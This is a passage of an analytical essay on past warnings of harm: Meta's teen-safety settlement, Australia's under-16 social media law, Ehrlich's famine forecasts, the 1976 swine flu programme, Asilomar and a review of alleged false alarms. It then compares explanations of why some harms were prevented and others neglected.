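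The largest settlement came on 26 August, a week into a trial that several states had brought in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and several territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had begun investigating after Haugen's documents appeared in 2021, so the leak was the trigger event in this case. Spread over ten years, the $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

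The new rules may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer a feed that does not use their data to choose posts. The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta will also withhold 30% of the money unless YouTube and TikTok adopt such limits and pay as much between them (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta has an interest in binding its competitors, as DuPont did when it accepted limits on CFCs.

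The settlement could also improve the evidence. CyberInsider reports that the settlement creates an independent research foundation and that Meta will give it data from users who consent. Teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who do not, but records of actual use would avoid errors caused by faulty memory. A court entered the settlement on the day it was announced, and Meta has six months to change its products, so nobody can yet say whether the limits work.

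### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted before the American courts did. Since December 2025 it has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The law penalizes companies, not children or parents. At least in theory, a child also misses much less under the law than by quitting alone, because their friends have all lost their accounts too.

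Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents before Australia's law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, but it often asked them to state their own age or relied on a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used fake accounts. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. The younger group's use might therefore have risen too without the law, though the sample is too small to be sure.

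Australia's online safety regulator found much the same in a survey of more than 4,000 people. *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about eight in ten teenagers were still on social media after three months, although the share of children with their own accounts had dropped from 52% to 42%. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so they had not obviously moved to those instead. The government compared the law to the minimum drinking age, which teenagers also break. The comparison is reasonable, but people know far more about how alcohol affects teenagers than about how social media does.

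These results show that the age checks were weak. They are almost no evidence of whether social media harms children, because the law has not yet kept enough children off it. If mental health among young Australians has not improved by 2027, supporters will be able to blame poor enforcement, and opponents will say that the theory was wrong. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards similar laws, and a country that enforced its limit strictly would be a much better test.

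The warning about young people's mental health is therefore unresolved. The Australian law came fourteen years after the paediatricians' report, but most Australian children are still online, so the response lag has probably not ended even there.

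## Warnings that proved wrong and how they change the comparison

Researchers still disagree about social media, but in the four older cases the main warnings of harm were right. Neither these famous cases nor the fourteen histories in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection show how much to trust a new warning, because they don't show how many other warnings were wrong. If scientists issued twenty serious warnings in the period the collection covers, fourteen true ones would mean that such warnings are usually right, but if they issued two thousand, nearly all of them could have been wrong.

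This is *selection bias*, in which the outcome of a case affects whether it gets onto the list. The choice of authors probably added to it. The European Environment Agency disclosed that most authors had taken part in the events they described. Joseph Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the gases that caused it. He knew the subject well, but editors rarely ask for a chapter from a scientist whose warning proved wrong.

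The comparison should therefore include some failed warnings as well as the true ones. Two of the best documented were about hunger and influenza, not a technology, but people faced the same decision about whether to act before the evidence was complete.

### Famine forecasts

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s, according to Cambridge Blog (2017). He was more careful in another passage, which the Christian group American Vision reproduces. There he expected massive famines "certainly by the early 1980's", but only if the pessimists were right, and then advised readers to plan as if they were.

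Famines in the 1970s killed perhaps a few million people, about a hundredth of the number Paul Ehrlich had forecast in *The Population Bomb*. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, quotes his claim that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". India had added well over 150 million by then and was feeding them, though many of them poorly. The undernourished share of the world's population fell from 33% in 1968, when the book was published, to about 16% in 2010, according to Wikipedia's article on the book.

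Ehrlich's defenders can appeal to the preparedness paradox. He argued that famine was avoided partly because birth rates fell, as he had urged. But lower birth rates can explain little of what happened by 1980, because a child not born in 1972 would have eaten very little by then. A lecture on the University of Pittsburgh website more plausibly credits Norman Borlaug and a few other plant breeders. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, after farmers began sowing Borlaug's short, high-yielding varieties. Ehrlich's defenders cannot claim this success as support for his warning, because the work was under way before his book came out and he had written that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programmes people started.

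In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important, but admitted that its scenarios were "way off", especially in their timing.

The policies Ehrlich recommended would have done great harm. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) objects to a scientific journal's tribute that called him a visionary and left out his support for forced sterilisation. He had wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. Its government had promoted birth control since the 1950s, so the campaign can't be attributed to one American book, but the fear of overpopulation he spread helped make it respectable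 abroad.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula put the population at roughly 180 billion divided by the years remaining until late 2026, so it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) retells the story. The curve did well for three decades, giving about 5 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. Then birth rates fell enough to slow growth, and when the day came last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The three had described only what would happen if growth continued as before, and thirty years of accuracy did not make that condition any more likely to hold.

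### Swine flu in 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* why experts took it seriously. New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one season and returned as an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, dangerous strains came back after sixty or seventy years. As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

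President Ford asked Congress in March for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The official committee never properly discussed this. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members reportedly rejected it during a break, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. They had some reason to worry, since the 1957 epidemic had arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began.

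Before vaccinations began, there was already evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers infected six volunteers, of whom four had minor symptoms, and an American study on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and the epidemic did not occur.

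Federal, state and local agencies had spent more than $124 million. Over 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the federal government another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses. The country also gained a national system for monitoring disease and learned a good deal about vaccines. This was a false alarm in the strict sense, since the virus did not spread even though four-fifths of the population went unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner are right that the decision to prepare was defensible given what people knew in March. Carrying on in the autumn is harder to defend, because no second outbreak had followed and the storage plan was still possible.

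### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that in 1974 a committee under Berg asked biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They did, although many disagreed with the request.

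In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California, with twelve journalists present, to decide whether to end the pause. They let most of the research resume under strict rules but barred experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes. Work judged riskier required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its funding.

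The agency relaxed the rules in stages over the following years as experiments went on without accidents. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he recalled that the committee had privately thought there was probably little or no danger. The delay was short, and human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine from the technique, was on sale by 1982.

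The gradual relaxation also helped show whether the strict rules had been needed. If they had stayed in place, a good safety record could have meant either that they worked or that they were unnecessary. Because laboratories went on working safely under weaker rules, the second explanation is much more likely. Officials could loosen the rules easily because they were funding conditions, whereas changing a statute would have required another vote in Congress. The weakness of funding conditions was that private companies followed them only voluntarily.

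### Radio, comics and moral panics

A *moral panic* is public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a group or habit that people see as a threat to society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book about British youth gangs. New media have set off many such alarms. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the 200 children she had studied were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and horror films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime in *Seduction of the Innocent*. The Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a censorship code so strict that it helped drive many titles off the market. When the historian Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers decades later, she found that he had altered and exaggerated what his young patients told him.

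Amy Orben, one of the researchers behind the Bradford trial, argued in 2020 that these alarms recur in a cycle. Psychologists start from nothing with each new medium, and by the time they have decent evidence, the public is worrying about the next one. This is a good reason to distrust early claims of addiction, but a weaker reason to dismiss the worry about social media, because radio and comics were not tailored to each child and nobody ran good experiments on them at the time. Radio did terrible harm later, when broadcasters in Rwanda incited genocide, but this was not the harm that parents in the 1930s feared from bedtime thrillers.

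### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency commissioned a review of false alarms for its second collection, in 2013, to fill a gap in its first. Hansen and Tickner based the review on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), which they had published with a colleague. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", looked through relevant websites, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books.

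They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist. They consulted international scientific panels first, then national ones, and used individual studies only where no panel had reported.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
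| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a crop disease. The sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label. The mechanism turned out not to apply to people. American regulators were slow to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food, although successive panels found the food safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to return and destroy much of the crop. The blight did return, but it caused far less damage than expected, probably because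 of the weather.

Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms does not show how often warnings are wrong, which would require starting from a list of warnings. Its cases came largely from critics of regulation, who had a reason to list every example they could find, including poor ones. The review shows that these critics were often wrong to call a warning a false alarm. It does not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, or the stronger claim in the trade publication BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are rarely false.

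The result also depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Four of 88 cases is under 5%, but 32 of the 88 were undecided, and many others did not count as false alarms for reasons unrelated to whether the danger existed. Hansen and Tickner classified another 32 as either real risks or false alarms, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. Their definition also requires that a regulator acted, which excludes some clear mistakes. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a study of 12 children, and large studies later found no link. In the meantime, British parents left many children unvaccinated. If all eleven alarms that led to no regulation were false, the share would rise to 15 of 43, or about a third. That is too high, because one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections.

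Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the team had called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. Some entries support him, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the table lists as a real risk although American food regulators consider it generally safe. Mobile phones also look more like a false alarm now than they did at the time of the team's review. In 2024 a World Health Organization-commissioned review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues found that using one probably does not raise the risk of brain cancer.

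Others objected to the agency itself. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained on the Cambridge Network website that the report was political and its confidence threshold subjective. The complaint about politics had some merit. The agency's director wrote at the start of the 2013 volume that there was "something profoundly wrong with the way we are living today", and another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle largely to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much proof. But the group misread the table when it wrote that Hansen and Tickner considered the danger of the MMR vaccine an open question, since Hansen and Tickner had reported that the reviews found no good evidence of danger.

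A fairer test would choose cases before anyone looked at how they turned out. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did something like this to compare European and American regulation, drawing 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000. They found neither side consistently more precautionary, as Garnett and Parsons (2017) report in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*. Wiener's team did not assess whether each risk was real, which would have taken far more work.

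### True warnings that people count as false

The list of 88 includes the destruction of the ozone layer, because a book published in 1994 had called it a false alarm. The list also includes acid rain, although a US government assessment found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, and that more forests might suffer if pollution did not fall.

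A true warning can look false when people act on it and prevent the harm. This preparedness paradox can badly distort a count of warnings. Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings are true, and that governments prevent the harm in 30 of those cases. Someone who judges the warnings by the damage will find ten true ones and conclude that 90% were false, when the real figure is 60%. If governments had prevented all 40 harms, the same method would count all 100 warnings as false.

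This error makes warnings seem less reliable than they are, while a collection of ignored warnings makes them seem more reliable than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. People still disagree even about individual cases such as the year 2000 problem. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, published in The Conversation, argues that the danger was real, and Quiggin expects the disagreement never to end.

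### How likely a harm must be

Governments can decide whether to act on a warning without knowing how often warnings are right. A simple rule is to act when

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss that action would avert > cost of acting.

Suppose a measure costs 10 and would avert half of a loss of 200. If the danger is real, the measure saves 100, so it is worth its cost if the danger is more than 10% likely. If the measure would avert only a tenth of the loss, it saves 20, and the danger has to be more than 50% likely.

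A government should follow this rule even though it will often act on false alarms. If it faces ten separate dangers like the one above, each with a 20% chance of being real, acting on all ten costs 100 and saves 200 on average, although about eight of the warnings will be false. Hansen and Tickner therefore did not need to show that false alarms are rare to defend precaution, and their critics would not refute it by finding more false alarms.

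Even when nobody knows the probability, the rule gives the minimum that would justify acting. The influenza epidemic of 1968 cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If Ford's $135 million programme could have averted half of a similar loss, it was worth starting at any probability above 7%. The programme actually reached only a fifth of the population and cost about $224 million, including the lawsuits. At that cost, if it would have averted a fifth of the loss, the probability had to exceed 29%. The White House budget office was right to ask how likely the epidemic was. A repeat of 1918 would have cost far more than 1968, so a much smaller chance of that could also have justified the programme.

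Decisions about whether to act on a warning should account for lost benefits and any new dangers, which are easy to overlook. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites. The average amount of nitrite left in cured meat later fell to a fifth of its earlier level without making botulism more likely. The National Academies similarly criticise simple rules that favour caution for assuming that removing a hazard takes no resources from other uses and creates no significant new risk.

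Waiting can be worth more than acting at once, even when acting passes the test. In the example above, if the probability is 12%, acting now gains 2 on average (12% of 100, minus 10). Suppose a year's research would settle whether the danger is real, and the measure would then avert 40% of the loss instead of half. The government would pay only if the danger was real, so waiting would gain 8.4 on average (12% of 70, which is the 80 averted minus 10). But if the measure would avert only a tenth of the loss after a year's delay, the gain from waiting falls to 1.2 and it is better to act now. Waiting makes sense only if people will learn something in time to use it. Officials would have learned little about asbestos by waiting a year, because the cancers took decades to appear, but they would have learned useful information about swine flu within a few months.

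Irreversible harm justifies acting at a lower probability, especially if people can undo the precaution, as they did after Asilomar. Some precautions, such as sterilisation, are also irreversible. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size also becomes awkward when the loss could be everyone. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider in New York State might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated that the chance was at most two in a hundred million and called this limit safe. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for an average of 120 deaths, and that nobody would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The 120 is an upper limit, not a forecast, but Kent's comparison is fair. He proposed a limit millions of times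 stricter.

The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A measure can pass easily and still be unjust if it harms one group to protect another, as Ehrlich's proposal to sterilise certain men would have done. Compensation can correct part of this injustice. The American government paid $83 million to people who said the swine flu vaccine had harmed them, but only after thousands had sued.

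## Which explanations fit all the cases

Britain went on using asbestos for most of a century despite strong evidence of harm, while governments agreed to limit CFCs within thirteen years on weaker evidence. A cost-benefit rule can be used to decide when a government should act on a warning, but it does not explain what governments did. Researchers have proposed many reasons for such differences. Most fit the case that suggested them, so the useful test is whether they also fit the others.

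The entries below cover leaded petrol in the United States, asbestos in Britain, and, for social media, only the mental health of young people.

| | Year 2000 problem | Ozone layer | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explicit prediction | 1979, Bemer | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1922, Clark | 1898, Deane | 2011, American paediatricians |
| First effective measure | 1998, presidential order | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1976, EPA limit | 1984 licensing and limits, or 1999 ban | None yet |
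| Response lag | 19 years | 13 years | 54 years | 86 or 101 years | 15 years so far |
| Outcome | Prevented | Prevented | Neglected | Neglected | Unresolved |
| Latency | Little or none | Decades | Years, often without clear symptoms | Often 20 to 50 years | Unknown |
| Who bore the harm | Mostly owners and their customers | Everyone, including later generations | The public, especially children | Workers, their families and neighbours | Young users |
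| Substitute | Corrected dates | Cheap for spray cans, later for other uses | Alcohol blends, known by 1922 | Some by the 1940s, most by the 1970s | Partial, such as apps without endless feeds |
| Number of producers | Countless owners | A few large firms | One company at first | A few large firms, many users | A few large firms |
| Trigger event | None | Ozone hole, 1985 | Bayway deaths, 1924 | Television documentary, 1982 | Leaked documents, 2021 |

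The two prevented harms have the shortest completed lags, but a lag is only a rough measure of failure. The year 2000 lag is nineteen years, or five if the warning is dated from de Jager's 1993 article, and waiting the extra fourteen years did little damage.

### Certainty of the science

Officials who ignore a warning often say that the science was unsettled. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy studied ignored warnings in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose accurate warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. According to Big Think, they look at the person who warns, the people with the power to act, the predicted event and the critics. IBM reports on its blog that they list 24 factors under these four headings.

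Clarke described two of the obstacles in a talk that MIT News reported. Decision-makers ask which other experts agree, and at an early stage few do. They also dismiss disasters that have never happened before, a tendency he calls "first occurrence syndrome".

Uncertainty and novelty are both real obstacles, but neither explains why some harms were prevented and others neglected. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain didn't ban asbestos until 35 years later. Three years before governments agreed to limit CFCs, the official American forecast of ozone loss had shrunk to 2 to 4%. Mégie (2006) notes that governments adopted strict rules on CFCs while the science was still very uncertain. Novelty doesn't explain the difference either. Governments limited CFCs even though the ozone hole was unprecedented, while asbestos stayed in use long after 1898, when doctors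 already knew that dusty trades damaged workers' lungs.

Another weakness of the checklist is that the past warnings in *Warnings* all came true, so they can't show whether a false alarm would score any lower. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) says that Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but that they never convincingly explain how.

The European Environment Agency compared its fourteen histories more systematically. It asked every author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what the consequences of their action or inaction were, and what others could learn. The agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws the answers together, reports that adequate information about the hazard often existed well before regulators took decisive action. Yet most of its twelve lessons are about improving information, for example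 by monitoring health over longer periods, looking for blind spots and consulting local people. It seems odd to recommend more information when officials often had enough already.

The editors' best reply is that information often did not reach the people who needed it, or that nobody had tried to get it. British officials took comfort from the lack of evidence that cows passed mad cow disease to their calves. Research on the question began only in 1989, three years after the disease was identified, and eventually showed that transmission did occur. Similarly, nobody followed up the early reports on asbestos before 1930. But missing information does not explain what happened with asbestos in the decades after 1964. The European Environment Agency's second collection, in 2013, added leaded petrol and put more of the blame on companies, attributing most of the historical harms to "irresponsible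 corporations" in its introduction.

How much proof the law required explains the outcomes better than how much proof was available. The EPA won in court on leaded petrol because it had to show only a significant risk. It lost on asbestos, despite stronger evidence of harm, because it had to rule out every milder measure. In its conclusions to the first collection, the European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and calls the choice between them political. This explanation does not apply to the year 2000 problem, because owners could repair their own computers without meeting a legal standard of proof.

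### Severity

Death tolls are an unfair test of whether people act on the worst dangers first, because neglect adds to the deaths. By that test, asbestos should have been among the first dangers addressed, but it killed so many people partly because it was neglected. Accidents allow a fairer comparison, since most of the damage is done before governments decide how to respond.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, reviewed several accidents and crises to see when a "warning shot" leads to a treaty. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest rating on the international severity scale. Governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but only a voluntary action plan after Fukushima. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet it led to major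 changes in how American nuclear plants trained operators and planned for emergencies.

Fear of a severe harm explains the cases somewhat better than the harm itself does. People feared that essential services would collapse in 2000, and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause many deaths from skin cancer. But Hamilton and Henderson also warned in 1925 that leaded petrol could poison people across the country. Predicting a severe harm can get people a hearing, as it got Hamilton and Henderson a national conference, without leading to action.

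### Deadlines and feedback

The fixed date helps explain why owners repaired their computers before 2000, but governments also protected the ozone layer, and that problem had no such date. Knowing the date also didn't make owners start early, as most did little for fifteen years after Bemer's warning.

Lawsuits created deadlines in two of the other cases. In 1973 a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide on lead in petrol, and the agency issued its lead rule. A legal settlement required the EPA to decide on CFCs by late 1987, and the United States signed the Montreal Protocol. But a deadline can also do harm when a hazard acts slowly. The Surgeon General's committee had about seven months to study leaded petrol, which was too short to detect slow poisoning, and its favourable report helped keep the fuel on sale for decades.

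People may also prevent harms more easily when they can quickly find out whether their efforts are working. For an AI Impacts survey of 20 past efforts to prepare for a threat, one researcher spent about half an hour on each effort and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how far ahead people acted, how new the threat was and how little feedback they had. The final score was an average that gave the most weight to acting early and to lack of feedback. The average case scored 5.6, and the highest, antibiotic resistance, scored 7.1.

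The researcher found more feedback than he had expected. The average score for lack of feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even the Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. AI Impacts had started from the common view that people preparing for advanced AI get very little feedback. It concluded that either this view is wrong or AI is a rare exception.

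These scores measure how early people acted and how little guidance they had, not whether they succeeded. *The Population Bomb* scored slightly higher than the year 2000 repairs, despite its failed forecasts. The speed of feedback fits some of the main cases but not others. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what failed, while British officials had to wait decades to learn whether their limits on asbestos dust were low enough. But governments protected the ozone layer even though it also responds slowly. With leaded petrol, children's blood lead fell within a few years once the EPA acted, but nobody had that feedback during the fifty years before. Quick feedback makes prevention easier and more reliable, but people receive it only after they start to act.

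### Who pays and who benefits

Gee and Greenberg argue that private interests are more likely to block prevention when more of the damage falls on other people. This fits the year 2000 problem, where owners would have suffered from faults in their own systems, and asbestos, where most of the damage fell on sick workers and their families. It also fits the American insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers.

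The ozone layer looks like a counterexample, since CFC makers stood to lose no more from its destruction than anybody else. The explanation still fits if the relevant decision-maker is the American government, which expected the country to gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. But allowing this choice makes the theory hard to refute, because somebody almost always gains from prevention. The United States as a whole would also have gained from removing lead from petrol, yet its government waited half a century. The theory can be tested only if we specify in advance whose gains and losses matter.

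Timing matters as well, because a cost that comes forty years later is unlikely to change a manager's mind. Asbestos companies eventually paid for much of the harm, but by then the managers who had kept quiet in the 1930s were long gone. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. A former director of Johns-Manville later argued that better warnings and dust control would probably have saved the shareholders' money as well as workers' lives.

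### What voters reward

Politicians have a similar problem, because they spend money on prevention now and may get no credit for it later. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with county-level data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared changes within each county and allowed for national swings, so a county's long-standing loyalty to one party could not produce the result.

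Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no measurable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

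Yet preparedness appears to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by about $7 in a single four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total. The larger figure assumes a 4% interest rate and a 6% annual loss in the projects' value. The margin of error in their underlying estimate puts that figure anywhere between about $3, which would still be a good return, and $27. It is also an average, so the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

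Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not collective relief, such as money for clearing debris. This may reflect a preference for receiving money rather than short-sightedness. If so, most prevention of technological harm is at a disadvantage, because its benefits, such as cleaner air, are not paid to individuals.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and his colleagues suggest that voters hear little about prevention and that politicians underestimate how popular it is.

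Both findings could be right, because people may want flood defences and still not reward a president for defences they have never heard of. But the election results are the better guide for a politician deciding what to fund, because people give up nothing by answering a survey and those surveyed were not a random sample.

Neither study explains why elected governments paid to protect the ozone layer when most of the benefits were decades away. One possible reason is that Americans already knew the spray cans in their bathrooms could damage the layer. That would fit the idea that voters can reward prevention if they notice it.

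### Substitutes

The Option Space lists "available solutions" as one of its conditions for a treaty, and says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs. That order is wrong, because regulation made the substitutes profitable.

Leaded petrol shows most clearly that having a substitute does not always lead to action. Engineers knew by 1922 that alcohol stopped engine knock, and drivers in other countries were already using alcohol blends. Substitutes for asbestos also spread slowly. A substitute does not replace a harmful product until people have reasons to sell it and to buy it.

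A phase-out that is otherwise going well can stall if there is no substitute. Airliners still carry halon fire extinguishers, and small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. A substitute therefore seems close to necessary for ending a harm completely, although having one does little to make people start a phase-out.

### The number of producers

A few companies should find it easier to agree on restraint than thousands would. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) looked for cases in which scientists or companies restricted themselves with little government involvement, and found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. These include the 1939 attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep research relevant to an atomic bomb from Germany, and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

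Efforts at self-restraint seemed more likely when the risk was prominent, the field was small and the government looked ready to intervene. Support from respected scientists and from "gatekeepers", such as journals or large consumer companies, also helped. But people tried to restrain themselves in all of these cases, so the cases cannot show how often a small field with a prominent risk does nothing.

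Leaded petrol had most of these features in 1925. A single company, Ethyl, sold the additive, newspapers had reported the deaths, several places had banned the fuel, and well-known scientists opposed it. Ethyl suspended sales but resumed them the next year. The Center on Long-Term Risk observed that governments usually follow voluntary restraint with formal rules. Here the federal government only suggested rules to the states.

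The number of producers does not explain all the cases. CFCs and leaded petrol each came from a few large firms, but the outcomes were opposite, and many separate owners repaired the year 2000 faults. Having few producers probably gives those producers more influence over the outcome, whichever outcome they want. DuPont could change the market for CFCs by switching to substitutes, and Ethyl could pay for nearly all the research on its own product.

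### Trigger events and policy windows

Several terms for a dramatic event overlap. In its list of warning signs, AI Impacts distinguishes trigger events from warning shots, using a stricter sense of "warning shot" that requires a global catastrophe. A "fire alarm" makes everyone aware that it is now acceptable to act, but it need not cause harm. The trigger events on the list include the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, which was followed in 1990 by a US law that phased in double hulls for tankers.

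The deaths at Bayway in 1924 quickly led to local bans and a national conference, but leaded petrol was back on sale within two years. The year 2000 computer repairs happened without a trigger event. AI Impacts credits the discovery of the ozone hole with both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but it can't have caused the Vienna Convention, which came two months before the discovery.

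The political scientist John Kingdon's theory helps explain why some trigger events lead to no major change. As The Option Space summarises it, major change becomes possible when a problem is undeniable, a workable solution exists and the politics are favourable. Together these open a brief "policy window", and somebody has to be ready to push a solution through before it closes. At the 1925 conference the deaths were undeniable and Hamilton was asking for another additive, but no federal law allowed the Public Health Service to restrict the fuel.

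Kingdon's theory fits all five cases, partly because it is so flexible. It is hard to know whether the politics are favourable until a law passes or fails, and anyone who already knows the result can always find signs that pointed to it. The theory is more useful as advice to prepare a proposal before the next crisis than for predicting which crisis will lead to change.

### Institutions ready beforehand

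The speed of the response to Chernobyl supports the idea that institutions need to exist before a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. American power companies had responded to Three Mile Island by creating an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied this after Chernobyl.

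Preparation also helped in the ozone case. In 1981, the UN Environment Programme set up a group to draft a convention, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Diplomats had already been working on the problem for four years when scientists discovered the ozone hole.

An institution may achieve little, as the asbestos case shows. Britain had factory inspectors throughout and rules on asbestos dust from 1931, but officials hardly enforced the rules. The World Health Organization existed long before COVID-19, but its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The United States did not join the treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement.

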